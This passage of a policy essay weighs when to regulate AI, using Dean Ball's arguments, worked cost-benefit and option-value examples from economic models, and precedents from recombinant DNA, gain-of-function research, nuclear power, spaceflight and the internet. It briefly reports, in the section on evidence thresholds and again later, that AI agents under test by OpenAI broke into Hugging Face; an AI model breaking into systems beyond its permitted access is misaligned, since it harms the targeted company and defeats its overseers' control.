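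Ball's main objection is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules narrow the choices available later. His example is open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify. If a few companies become immensely powerful, open-source models may be an important check on them, and a rule written today could destroy that check before anyone knows it is needed. He concedes that open-source AI might also turn out to be terrible. Because nobody knows yet, he thinks governments can take small steps but not big, ambitious ones.

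He makes a similar argument about models that learn new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by letting a model read far more text at once, which would change little about how to govern it. Or they might build a model that continually updates its own weights, which would create very different risks because people would no longer be using the model the developer tested. A law written for one design could be badly wrong for the other.

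This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to laws. A law is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects. By the time they are clear, companies have organized themselves around it, and some profit from keeping it. Ball also thinks people need more confidence to impose a policy on millions of others than to bet their own money. He doesn't think being 60 or 70 percent sure of a vision of the future is enough to justify imposing a policy.

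Ball accepts some early action. Mathematicians have strong reason to believe that a powerful quantum computer could break today's encryption, so the US government has set standards for new encryption before such a computer exists. Ball also wants governments to prepare defenses against biological and computer attacks. Wiblin, who interviewed him, lists transparency requirements and whistleblower protections among his exceptions, because they would help in almost any future. These two overlap with the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. Most of the other exceptions concern dangers that work in familiar ways.

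New evidence has also changed Ball's mind. He opposed SB 1047, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Ball concluded that capabilities would rise quickly. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. He has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he will build a policy team at OpenAI, so he now has a stake in the outcome.

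Wiblin objected on the podcast that the technology will never stop changing. A government that waits until a danger is clear may also have no time to hire staff and write rules. Starting early lets it learn from its mistakes.

Events in 2026 gave some support to Wiblin. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could quickly find flaws in widely used software. The company shared it with only about 50 large technology firms, so they could fix the flaws before criminals found them. In *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, Edesess (2026) thinks this vindicates waiting, because the company acted quickly and it is hard to imagine a regulation that would have produced the same result. He recommends that the industry set its own standards first.

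But the White House intervened in the release of Mythos, although no law gave it specific authority to block a model or set out when it should do so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Ball himself called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Rinehart writes in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) that Mythos changed the terms of the whole American debate. Waiting can therefore create path dependence too, because officials who improvise in an emergency set precedents that nobody debated.

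### How much evidence each rule needs

Ball and Casper and colleagues want a government to know more before it restricts a technology than before it asks questions about it. A simple calculation shows why. A rule is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost, so:

chance of harm needed to justify a rule = cost of the rule ÷ (share of harm it prevents × size of the harm)

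This example uses the accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The reporting duty below costs $200 million a year, the same as the specialists in the earlier compliance example. The other figures are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Cost per year | Share of such accidents prevented | Chance of an accident per year needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $200 million | 1% | 0.2% |
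| Licence | $50 billion | 50% | 1% |
| Ban on frontier models | $1 trillion | 100% | 10% |

The risk of an accident must be 50 times as high to justify the ban as to justify the reporting duty, even though the duty prevents only one accident in a hundred. If a licence is also an option, the ban needs even stronger evidence. It would cost $950 billion more than the licence and prevent only the half of accidents that the licence would not prevent, so the chance of an accident would have to be above 19 percent. The calculation leaves out what officials would learn from the reports, which is another reason to start with reporting.

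Even rules that impose little burden require some evidence that they work. If the reporting duty prevented only one accident in 10,000, the chance of an accident would have to be 20 percent to justify it, twice the chance needed to justify the ban. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration requirement practically negligible, but a badly written reporting rule can miss the events it is meant to catch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the break-in fits poorly with the Act's definition of a "serious incident". The definition covers deaths, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property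 or the environment. Only harm to property is a plausible match. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems in use and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

A narrow ban, on the other hand, may need very little evidence. Suppose a ban on publishing instructions for making a pandemic virus prevents a tenth of the accidents and costs society $10 million a year, because few people have a good use for the instructions. A one in 100,000 chance of an accident each year would justify the ban.

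Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate these chances. But officials only need to judge whether the risk is above or below each measure's threshold, which doesn't take an exact figure. If they thought the chance of the accident was between 0.5 and 5 percent a year, every value in that range would justify the reporting duty, most would justify the licence, and none would justify the ban on frontier models.

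## When waiting is worth it

A government can postpone a decision, and the delay is valuable if it brings information and the alternative can't be undone. Option value is the economists' term for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry reached a similar result independently that year. Developing a valley can't be undone, whereas preserving it leaves the chance to decide later, with better information, whether to build. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving ignores that chance, so it makes building look too good.

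### A worked example

Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it to everyone in either period causes an irreversible loss of 150. People keep using it afterwards because the damage is already done.

| Policy | Arithmetic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait, and learn the truth meanwhile | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
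| Wait, and learn nothing | No release | 0 |
| Release at one-tenth scale, and learn the truth | 1 − 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 10 | 8.5 |
| Release under a law | 10 + 10 − 2 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 | 11 |
| Release under a law that lapses if the technology proves safe | 11 + 0.9 × 2 | 12.8 |

A government that considered only the first row would approve the release, because 5 is better than nothing. But if researchers will discover the truth during the first period, the government does better to wait and release the technology only if it is safe. If they discover nothing, waiting is worthless, because by the second period the technology could bring only one more benefit of 10 against the same expected loss of 15, and the government would never release it.

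The small release makes sense when only use can reveal the danger. It brings a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 1.5. The government ends it after one period and, if the technology is safe, releases it to everyone. This approach is slightly worse than waiting for free information, but much better than waiting for information that never comes.

The law costs 2 per period and cuts the loss from 150 to 50. It is the only policy here that beats immediate release even if nobody learns anything. If people learn in the first period whether the technology is safe, a law that lapses when it is safe saves another 2 in nine cases out of ten.

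Changing one assumption at a time shows what this ranking depends on:

- If the chance of danger is below about 7 percent, releasing now is better than waiting.
- If waiting might fail to expose a danger, it beats immediate release only if it would expose an existing danger at least 71 percent of the time.
- If full use reveals the danger, and withdrawing the technology after one period would avoid more than a third of the damage, releasing now is better than waiting.
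- If the law leaves a loss of more than 70, waiting for the truth is better than releasing under a permanent law.
- If the technology lasts for ten periods, releasing now is worth 85 and waiting one period is worth 81. But if a disaster also ended the benefits, releasing now would be worth only 76.

The advice to wait and see is therefore incomplete without an account of what people will learn by waiting, and how they will learn it. The economic models below differ mainly on this point.

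### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly a new technology should spread through an economy. In the model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that use the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some of them can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

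Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is. In one illustration, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

A sector should adopt the new technology when:

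extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

If the sector is stuck with the new technology, the loss is the present value of all later damage, plus what the sector could have produced with the old technology, minus what it still produces with the new one.

Suppose the yearly damage after a disaster in some sector would be twice the new technology's output, and the old technology's output is 100. At the slower of the illustration's two growth rates, the new technology produces 113 after 20 years, a gain of 13. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps the sector is only about 0.2 percent, but the loss would last forever and total about 13,000. The expected loss is therefore 27, so the sector should wait. After 40 years, the gain is 27 and the expected loss is less than 12, so the sector should adopt the new technology.

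Adoption should be gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could do, from one to five times their output in the illustration. The safest sectors should switch first, and the others should follow as disaster comes to seem less likely. By the formula above, about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years and about 78 percent after 40. Adoption speeds up because expected damage is proportional to the probability of disaster. When that probability halves, switching becomes worthwhile for sectors with roughly twice as much potential damage.

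A surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years; if it grows 1.8 points faster, it should take almost 60. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it, while a permanent disaster would spoil nearly all of it.

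Both reasons depend heavily on the assumptions. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman try a version in which the damage doesn't grow with the technology's capability. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks, because a better model finds more flaws. The numbers they chose exaggerate the second reason, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number of years. In the 60-year case, they discount the future at 4 percent a year while the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, so its output a century from now counts for 82 percent as much as its output today.

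Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose that AI could do damage of 5 on social media, of which the companies would bear 1, and damage of 2 in accounting, of which the accountants would bear 1.5. It would be better for society if accounting adopted first, but the social media companies adopt first because they would bear less damage themselves. A uniform tax delays both sectors without changing the order. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order, but officials would need to know the potential damage in every sector.

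Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler policy called a regulatory sandbox. The government bans the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the others choose whether to use it. They prove that some sandbox improves on leaving firms alone if no firm bears the full damage and sectors differ only in damage. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone. Officials still have to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but they no longer need an exact figure for each.

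### Learning from use

In that model, society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans, in his paper on learning about AI's harms, calls this lab learning. He contrasts it with learning by doing, in which society can discover the danger only if people use the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely.

The table below applies his two-period model to invented figures. Full use brings benefits of 10 per period, and a dangerous technology does damage of 50 per period. Each entry is the share of potential users who should have the technology in the first period.

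| Chance that it is dangerous | Nobody can learn | People learn from use, and release is reversible | People learn from use, and release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the 30 percent row, full release has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 in the first period. But the government learns from the release whether the technology is dangerous, and can withdraw it if it is. The 70 percent chance of another safe 10 is worth 7, so the release is worth 2 in total. Without that information, the government would never release the technology, so in this case the need to learn about the risk is a reason to release it sooner.

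If a release is irreversible, the chance to learn from use leads optimistic governments to release a technology more slowly and some pessimistic ones to release it sooner. At a 15 percent chance of danger, a government that could learn nothing would release the technology to everyone. A government that can learn holds some of it back, because a partial release will probably expose the danger while limiting the permanent damage. At 22 percent, a government that could learn nothing would release nothing, but one that can learn releases some, accepting some permanent damage to find out whether the technology is dangerous. At 30 percent, even a government that can learn releases nothing, because the expected damage outweighs the value of the information.

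How much officials can learn from laboratory tests, rather than from public use, depends on the technology. Gans notes that officials already screen medicines and buildings in advance, and that testing works if the product behaves in use as it did in the test. It works less well if people change their own behavior in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may be harmless for a week and still change what millions of people do over several years. Because lab testing may be the cheapest way to learn, Gans thinks governments should try to make it more accurate. He also thinks they should fund several AI designs, so that there is an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

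Preparing for harm also affects whether waiting is worth it. Strong cyber defenses reduce a government's losses from a dangerous release. If people learn about the technology by using it and can withdraw it, the government therefore gains less from rushing to discover the danger. If people instead learn in the lab and releases can't be reversed, better defenses are a reason to release more in the first period.

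Learning from use works only if a small release can do only a little harm. In the first example, a release at one-tenth scale put only one-tenth of the loss at risk. If a single malicious user could cause the entire loss of 150, the same trial would be worth 1 − 15 + 9 = −5. Trying an AI tutor in a few schools limits the possible harm, but publishing a model that can help design a virus does not. Laboratory tests can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

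### How much risk is growth worth?

Even a government that knows everything about a technology may face a risk it cannot remove. Jones, who also estimated how much to spend on AI safety, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but every year of using it brings a fixed chance of extinction. People should continue as long as:

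yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

A year of life in the United States is valued at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is worth 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. At 2 percent a year, the loss is worth 12 percent, and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

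In the 1 percent case, people should still stop eventually. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

| How welfare rises with consumption | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
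|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in every row, so a government that knew both exactly could still reasonably choose to use the AI for 40 years or for two and a half.

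The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble on the day people adopt the AI. If they don't adopt it, growth stays at the ordinary 2 percent a year. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the last, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. They should accept only 7.1 percent even if the AI made consumption infinite overnight, because welfare has an upper limit. If each doubling adds nearly as much as the last, they should accept up to 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for infinite consumption. Jones finds such conclusions unappealing, and takes this as a reason to prefer versions of the model in which welfare has an upper limit.

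If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the acceptable risk in the 4.9 percent case would rise to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of death.

Giving much more weight to the distant future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones tests this by lowering the discount rate in the version of the model where welfare levels off fastest and AI makes consumption infinite. If AI has no effect on death rates, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6 to 0.9 percent, because there is more future to lose. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

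That 91 percent is hard to take as advice because it comes partly from treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

Waiting also has no option value in his model, because nobody learns anything in the meantime and the risk stays the same. Jones notes that if safety research could reduce the risk, it might be best to delay until the research stopped helping. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to pause. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error in the original results and posted new code, under which pausing is best in some cases.

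### When only the developer knows

Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Jones all assume that the government knows as much about the risk as anyone, but AI companies often know more than officials do. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly.

A developer may be confident enough in a technology's safety to continue when the public would want it to stop. Suppose the next stage of development is worth 10 each to the developer and the public if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the developer loses 50 and the public loses 150. The developer will continue if it thinks the chance of danger is below 1 in 6, but the public would want it to stop unless the chance is below 1 in 16. At a 10 percent chance, the developer continues and the public's expected loss is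 6. A regulator who sees only that the developer continued can't tell whether it believes the chance is 10 percent or 1 percent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a fixed fee for entering the field, combined with a hard limit on how far development may go, does best under the worst possible pattern of learning. Up to the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so it stops early only if its own tests discourage it. The public has more to lose, so it would want the developer to stop then too. At the limit, the developer has to stop even if it is still optimistic.

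An ordinary tax on each step of development can fail to protect the public. The worst case is a danger that could come to light at any stage but usually doesn't. Each stage without bad news makes the developer slightly more confident, just enough to pay the tax and continue, so if the technology is dangerous, the developer may find out only when it is very advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, the public's expected loss can grow without bound as the technology advances. A tax that rises steeply enough can serve as that limit.

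A fixed limit would block a safe technology forever. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the regulator raise the limit after good news and lower it after bad news. The regulator has to gather this news itself, because a developer that wants to continue has little reason to report its doubts. This strengthens the case for a government testing center that employs its own experts.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning as time passes. Some side effects appear only when many people use a technology, others only after enough years, and some only when both conditions hold. The policy that does best in the worst case is then a speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. A developer that goes more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep the option of staying small if bad news arrives,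 and the public benefits from that option too.

Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would always want to keep. Under the others, the regulator may later prefer to change the rules, and a developer who expects this can stop early or push ahead to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower growth gives people time to make a technology safer, even if nobody learns anything new about it. Anthropic showed Mythos to about 50 firms first to gain this kind of time.

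The drawback of the guarantee is that the limit sometimes stops a developer who has excellent evidence of safety. The limit is best suited to dangers so severe that the worst case should dominate the decision. The regulator also needs a measure of scale that it can enforce. Computing power is the obvious candidate for AI, but Ball pointed out that thresholds based on it missed the first reasoning models.

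### What the models leave out

| Model | What people learn | How they learn it | What is irreversible | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming | Time passes without one | Some sectors cannot switch back | Adopt gradually, safest sectors first |
| Gans | Whether the technology is harmful | People use it | Nothing in one version, all use in the other | Go faster if release is reversible, otherwise release to some |
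| Jones | Nothing | They do not | Extinction | Accept little risk, unless AI greatly extends lives or welfare has no ceiling |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | Whether the technology is harmful | The developer learns privately as it advances | All development | Set a hard limit and move it as the regulator learns |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | Whether the technology is harmful | Both use and time | All increases in scale | Cap the scale at each date |

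All five models have one government and no foreign rivals. In the first example, suppose that another country releases the technology to everyone now and that any damage would be worldwide. Waiting at home then prevents no damage and gives up a benefit of 10. If the damage would stay within the country that released the technology, waiting becomes more attractive, because the country that waits can learn from the other's experience without risking the damage itself. Each country would then prefer the other to go first. Gans mentions this spillover and notes that it usually leads to too little learning.

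None of the models includes several developers racing to build the same thing either. If ten companies each run a trial at one-tenth scale, together they have released the technology to everyone, so capping each company's trial doesn't limit the total. A company that waits may also lose its market to one that doesn't, as the careful developers did in the race model by Han and colleagues, so it may be unable to wait even if it recognizes the option value of doing so.

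In the models, governments can also change taxes and limits as soon as they learn something. A regulator would want to keep the speed limit, but a divided legislature might not be able to adjust it. Suppose the technology in the first example lasts for ten periods. With no law, releasing it now is worth 85. A law that lapses after the first period if the technology proves safe raises the value to 91.2. If the same law can never be repealed, it removes 20 in value over the ten periods to prevent an expected loss of 10, and the value drops to 75.

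## Grants with conditions, and other mixtures, in five earlier technologies

A conditional grant is public money that the recipient keeps only by following set rules, so it both funds and restricts research. An agency can often change those rules without a new law, even when the legislature is too divided to amend existing laws.

Rules attached to a grant work only if the recipient has enough to lose. Suppose a safety rule costs a laboratory $1 million a year. A laboratory with a $10 million annual grant will follow the rule, but one with a $500,000 grant would do better to give up the money. The government can make violations riskier by threatening a laboratory's other funding too. Suppose a laboratory receives $2 million a year in federal money, and a private donor offers to pay for a dangerous experiment that is worth $3 million to the laboratory. The government can't stop the experiment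 by refusing to fund it. But if the laboratory would lose all its federal money for five years, it would be risking $10 million to gain $3 million. It would turn the donor down if it thought officials had more than a 30 percent chance of finding out.

The law limits the conditions a government can attach to a grant. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013, for example, that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded program.

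American governments have also mixed support with restriction by setting safety terms for what they buy, limiting an industry's liability while requiring it to carry insurance, and promising not to regulate for some years.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to agree on how to resume them. NIH, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and researchers had to use strains of bacteria too weak to survive well outside the lab. NIH acted on a plausible fear, before anyone had shown that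 the experiments could create a dangerous organism.

NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines bound its grant recipients. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies funding the research adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to comply. But a company using its own money could legally ignore them. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find a way to apply them to everyone. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that some federal law would eventually follow.

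Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. Their sponsors broadly agreed on using NIH's safety standards, but not on how to administer them or whether federal law should override state and local laws, which is called preemption. The House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy's Senate bill would have allowed them, The Harvard Crimson reported. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend some experiments while a citizens' board studied the danger. It then let them resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

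Scientific opinion was also changing. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece against regulation, reported that by April 1977 several originators of the guidelines thought they had greatly overstated the risk. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again over the next few years. In 1982, human insulin became the first medicine made by altered bacteria to be sold in the United States.

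This is the most encouraging of the five cases. Research resumed after a short pause, and NIH could relax the rules without waiting for Congress. But the good outcome doesn't prove that the guidelines prevented any harm, because the experiments may have been safe all along. It also doesn't prove that companies will follow voluntary rules in general, because in 1977 they had good reason to expect a law if they didn't comply.

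### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two teams with NIH funding announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The accidents showed that good laboratories make mistakes, but nobody could say how likely a mistake was to start a pandemic.

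In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects before they received money, and only a handful went through it. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order furthered his administration's theory that Covid came from a laboratory in Wuhan, Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported. Scientists still dispute that theory. The science office missed its deadline, disappointing critics of the research who had expected tough limits, according to Reason (2025).

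The replacement came in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews projects that might fall under the ban. Recipients have to certify that they comply, and the certificate's wording helps the government sue for fraud if they lie. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

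These strong conditions do not reach everyone. A university with federal life-science funding must check all its biology research and report risky privately funded projects, but the policy only encourages it to stop them, so the donor's experiment in the earlier example could still go ahead. A company that takes no federal money has no duties under the policy, although ignoring it may hurt the company's chances of getting federal money later. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a statute. The policy also leaves out most purely computational work, so a scientist could use AI to design a dangerous virus without breaking the funding rules, but could not use federal money to build it.

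In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious disease experts say the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the previous rules relied on a list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on what a project might lead to. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by using an unlisted microbe, but researchers are also less sure which work the rules cover.

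NIH could loosen its DNA guidelines quickly because they were not a statute. The rules on gain-of-function research aren't a statute either, and successive administrations have changed them five times in twelve years, so a researcher who starts a six-year project can't know whether the government will still allow it in year three.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the AEC to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers, while continuing to make weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs were incompatible within one agency. They created a dual-mandate problem, in which an agency whose success depends on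 an industry's growth has a reason to regulate that industry's dangers leniently.

The Atomic Energy Commission offered companies research in government laboratories, money for research of their own, and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel. It also tried to keep safety rules light. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the benefits of nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The government's experimental reactors had a good safety record, but engineers didn't know how radiation would affect some reactor materials or how long metals would last under stress.

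The AEC therefore issued licences in two steps. A utility could start building once it gave "reasonable assurance" that its plant would be safe, but it had to satisfy the AEC fully before loading fuel. This left time to learn, but by then the utility had spent most of the money for the plant, so a refusal would have been very costly. In 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison asked to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC approved construction despite its expert advisers' reservations. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

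Companies were also afraid of being sued. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for an accident, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million of the damages. The industry has since taken over that obligation. Each reactor now carries $500 million in insurance, and after an accident anywhere in the country, the owners of all 95 covered reactors would have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that this caps the industry's liability at about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether victims received more.

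The Act is part subsidy and part regulation. Critics say it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident, but it also guarantees some money for victims (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Because plant owners share the payments, each has a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

The subsidy is hard to measure because it depends on the chance of a disaster. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, $83.7 billion of it above the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is worth about $837,000 per reactor a year, a tiny amount for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the subsidy is worth $83.7 million. When the cap was about $10 billion, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power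 from a new plant.

During the 1960s, critics increasingly accused the Atomic Energy Commission of setting weak standards for radiation, reactor safety and plant location. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress created the NRC that year as the regulator, and promotion went to what became the Department of Energy.

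The separation has recently weakened. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Energy Department officials sit on a committee that steers changes at the NRC, and that the White House must approve the NRC's significant draft rules. Three NRC and Energy Department officials said anonymously that the NRC no longer made major decisions without the consent of the department or the White House. The White House replied that regulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades. Since 2025 the Energy Department has also authorized new kinds of test reactors itself, and the NRC will let companies reuse the results when they apply for commercial licences. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC says it will still judge safety independently.

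Reusing good test data can save time without lowering any standard, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the NRC accepted the data because it was good or because the Energy Department wanted the reactor built. Political control also doesn't always speed things up. The NRC was ready to publish draft rules for fusion in May 2025, but they were still with the White House in February 2026.

The history doesn't show whether splitting the Atomic Energy Commission helped or hurt. Nuclear construction slowed sharply afterwards, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing, among other causes. He calls the current overhaul an experiment to test whether overregulation was responsible.

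### Human spaceflight

In 2004, the year of the first private crewed flight to space, Congress put the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of the safety of people on commercial spacecraft, but barred it from proposing most safety rules for them for eight years to give the industry time to develop. This "learning period" was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 1, 2028, the date still listed on the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page.

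Companies still need a launch licence, which protects people on the ground. They must also warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the spacecraft. The FAA may act sooner if a flight kills or seriously injures someone on board, or nearly does. In 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed during a test, killing one of its crew, but the FAA issued no new rules and the accident investigators didn't recommend any.

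No passenger had died by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), but there had been only 51 flights. One of 36 suborbital flights ended in disaster, and none of the 15 or so orbital ones did. So few flights provide very little evidence about safety. Even if every orbital flight had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there would be a 46 percent chance of 15 in a row without one.

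The learning period did not produce as much learning as Congress hoped. The industry was supposed to develop voluntary safety standards, but the FAA says progress has been slower than expected, and that the lack of regulation may be part of the reason. RAND, a research organization that studied the question for Congress, found no sign that the ban had helped. Companies are reluctant to share accident information with competitors, and the ban gives them no incentive to do so.

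RAND and the FAA wanted the ban to end. The companies wanted to keep it because they feared early rules would freeze their designs and make spaceflight less safe in the long run. An industry advisory committee said regulation should wait until flights were routine, which could take decades. The FAA had proposed ways to judge whether the industry was ready, such as the industry's progress on standards, but set no targets. Congress therefore had no agreed test and kept extending the ban.

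NASA didn't have to wait, because it was a customer. It required companies carrying its astronauts to show that their designs had no more than a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. SpaceX uses the same kind of capsule for private passengers, so they benefit from NASA's requirement too. This is probably the best precedent for using the government's power as a buyer to make a technology safer.

Commercial spaceflight is a weaker precedent for leaving AI alone. Space passengers knowingly accept the danger, while an AI accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The law also requires the FAA to promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it. Congress removed a similar duty to promote ordinary aviation in 1996, after a high-profile crash.

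### The internet

The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon's research agency funded and that made its first connections in 1969. In the 1980s, NSF built a faster network for universities. As a condition of NSF's funding, the main lines were reserved for research and education, and companies could not use them for ordinary business. Private firms therefore built their own networks, and in 1992 Congress gave NSF more freedom to support networks that also carried commercial traffic. NSF shut down its main network in 1995 because private carriers could now do the job, and this ended its power to set conditions.

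Congress and the Clinton administration then chose light rules. A 1996 law, now known as Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Like the Price-Anderson Act, it reduced an industry's liability, but it did not require websites to buy insurance or set money aside for victims. In 1997 the administration said that the private sector should lead the development of online commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. The internet still had some rules, including 1998 laws on online copyright and children's privacy.

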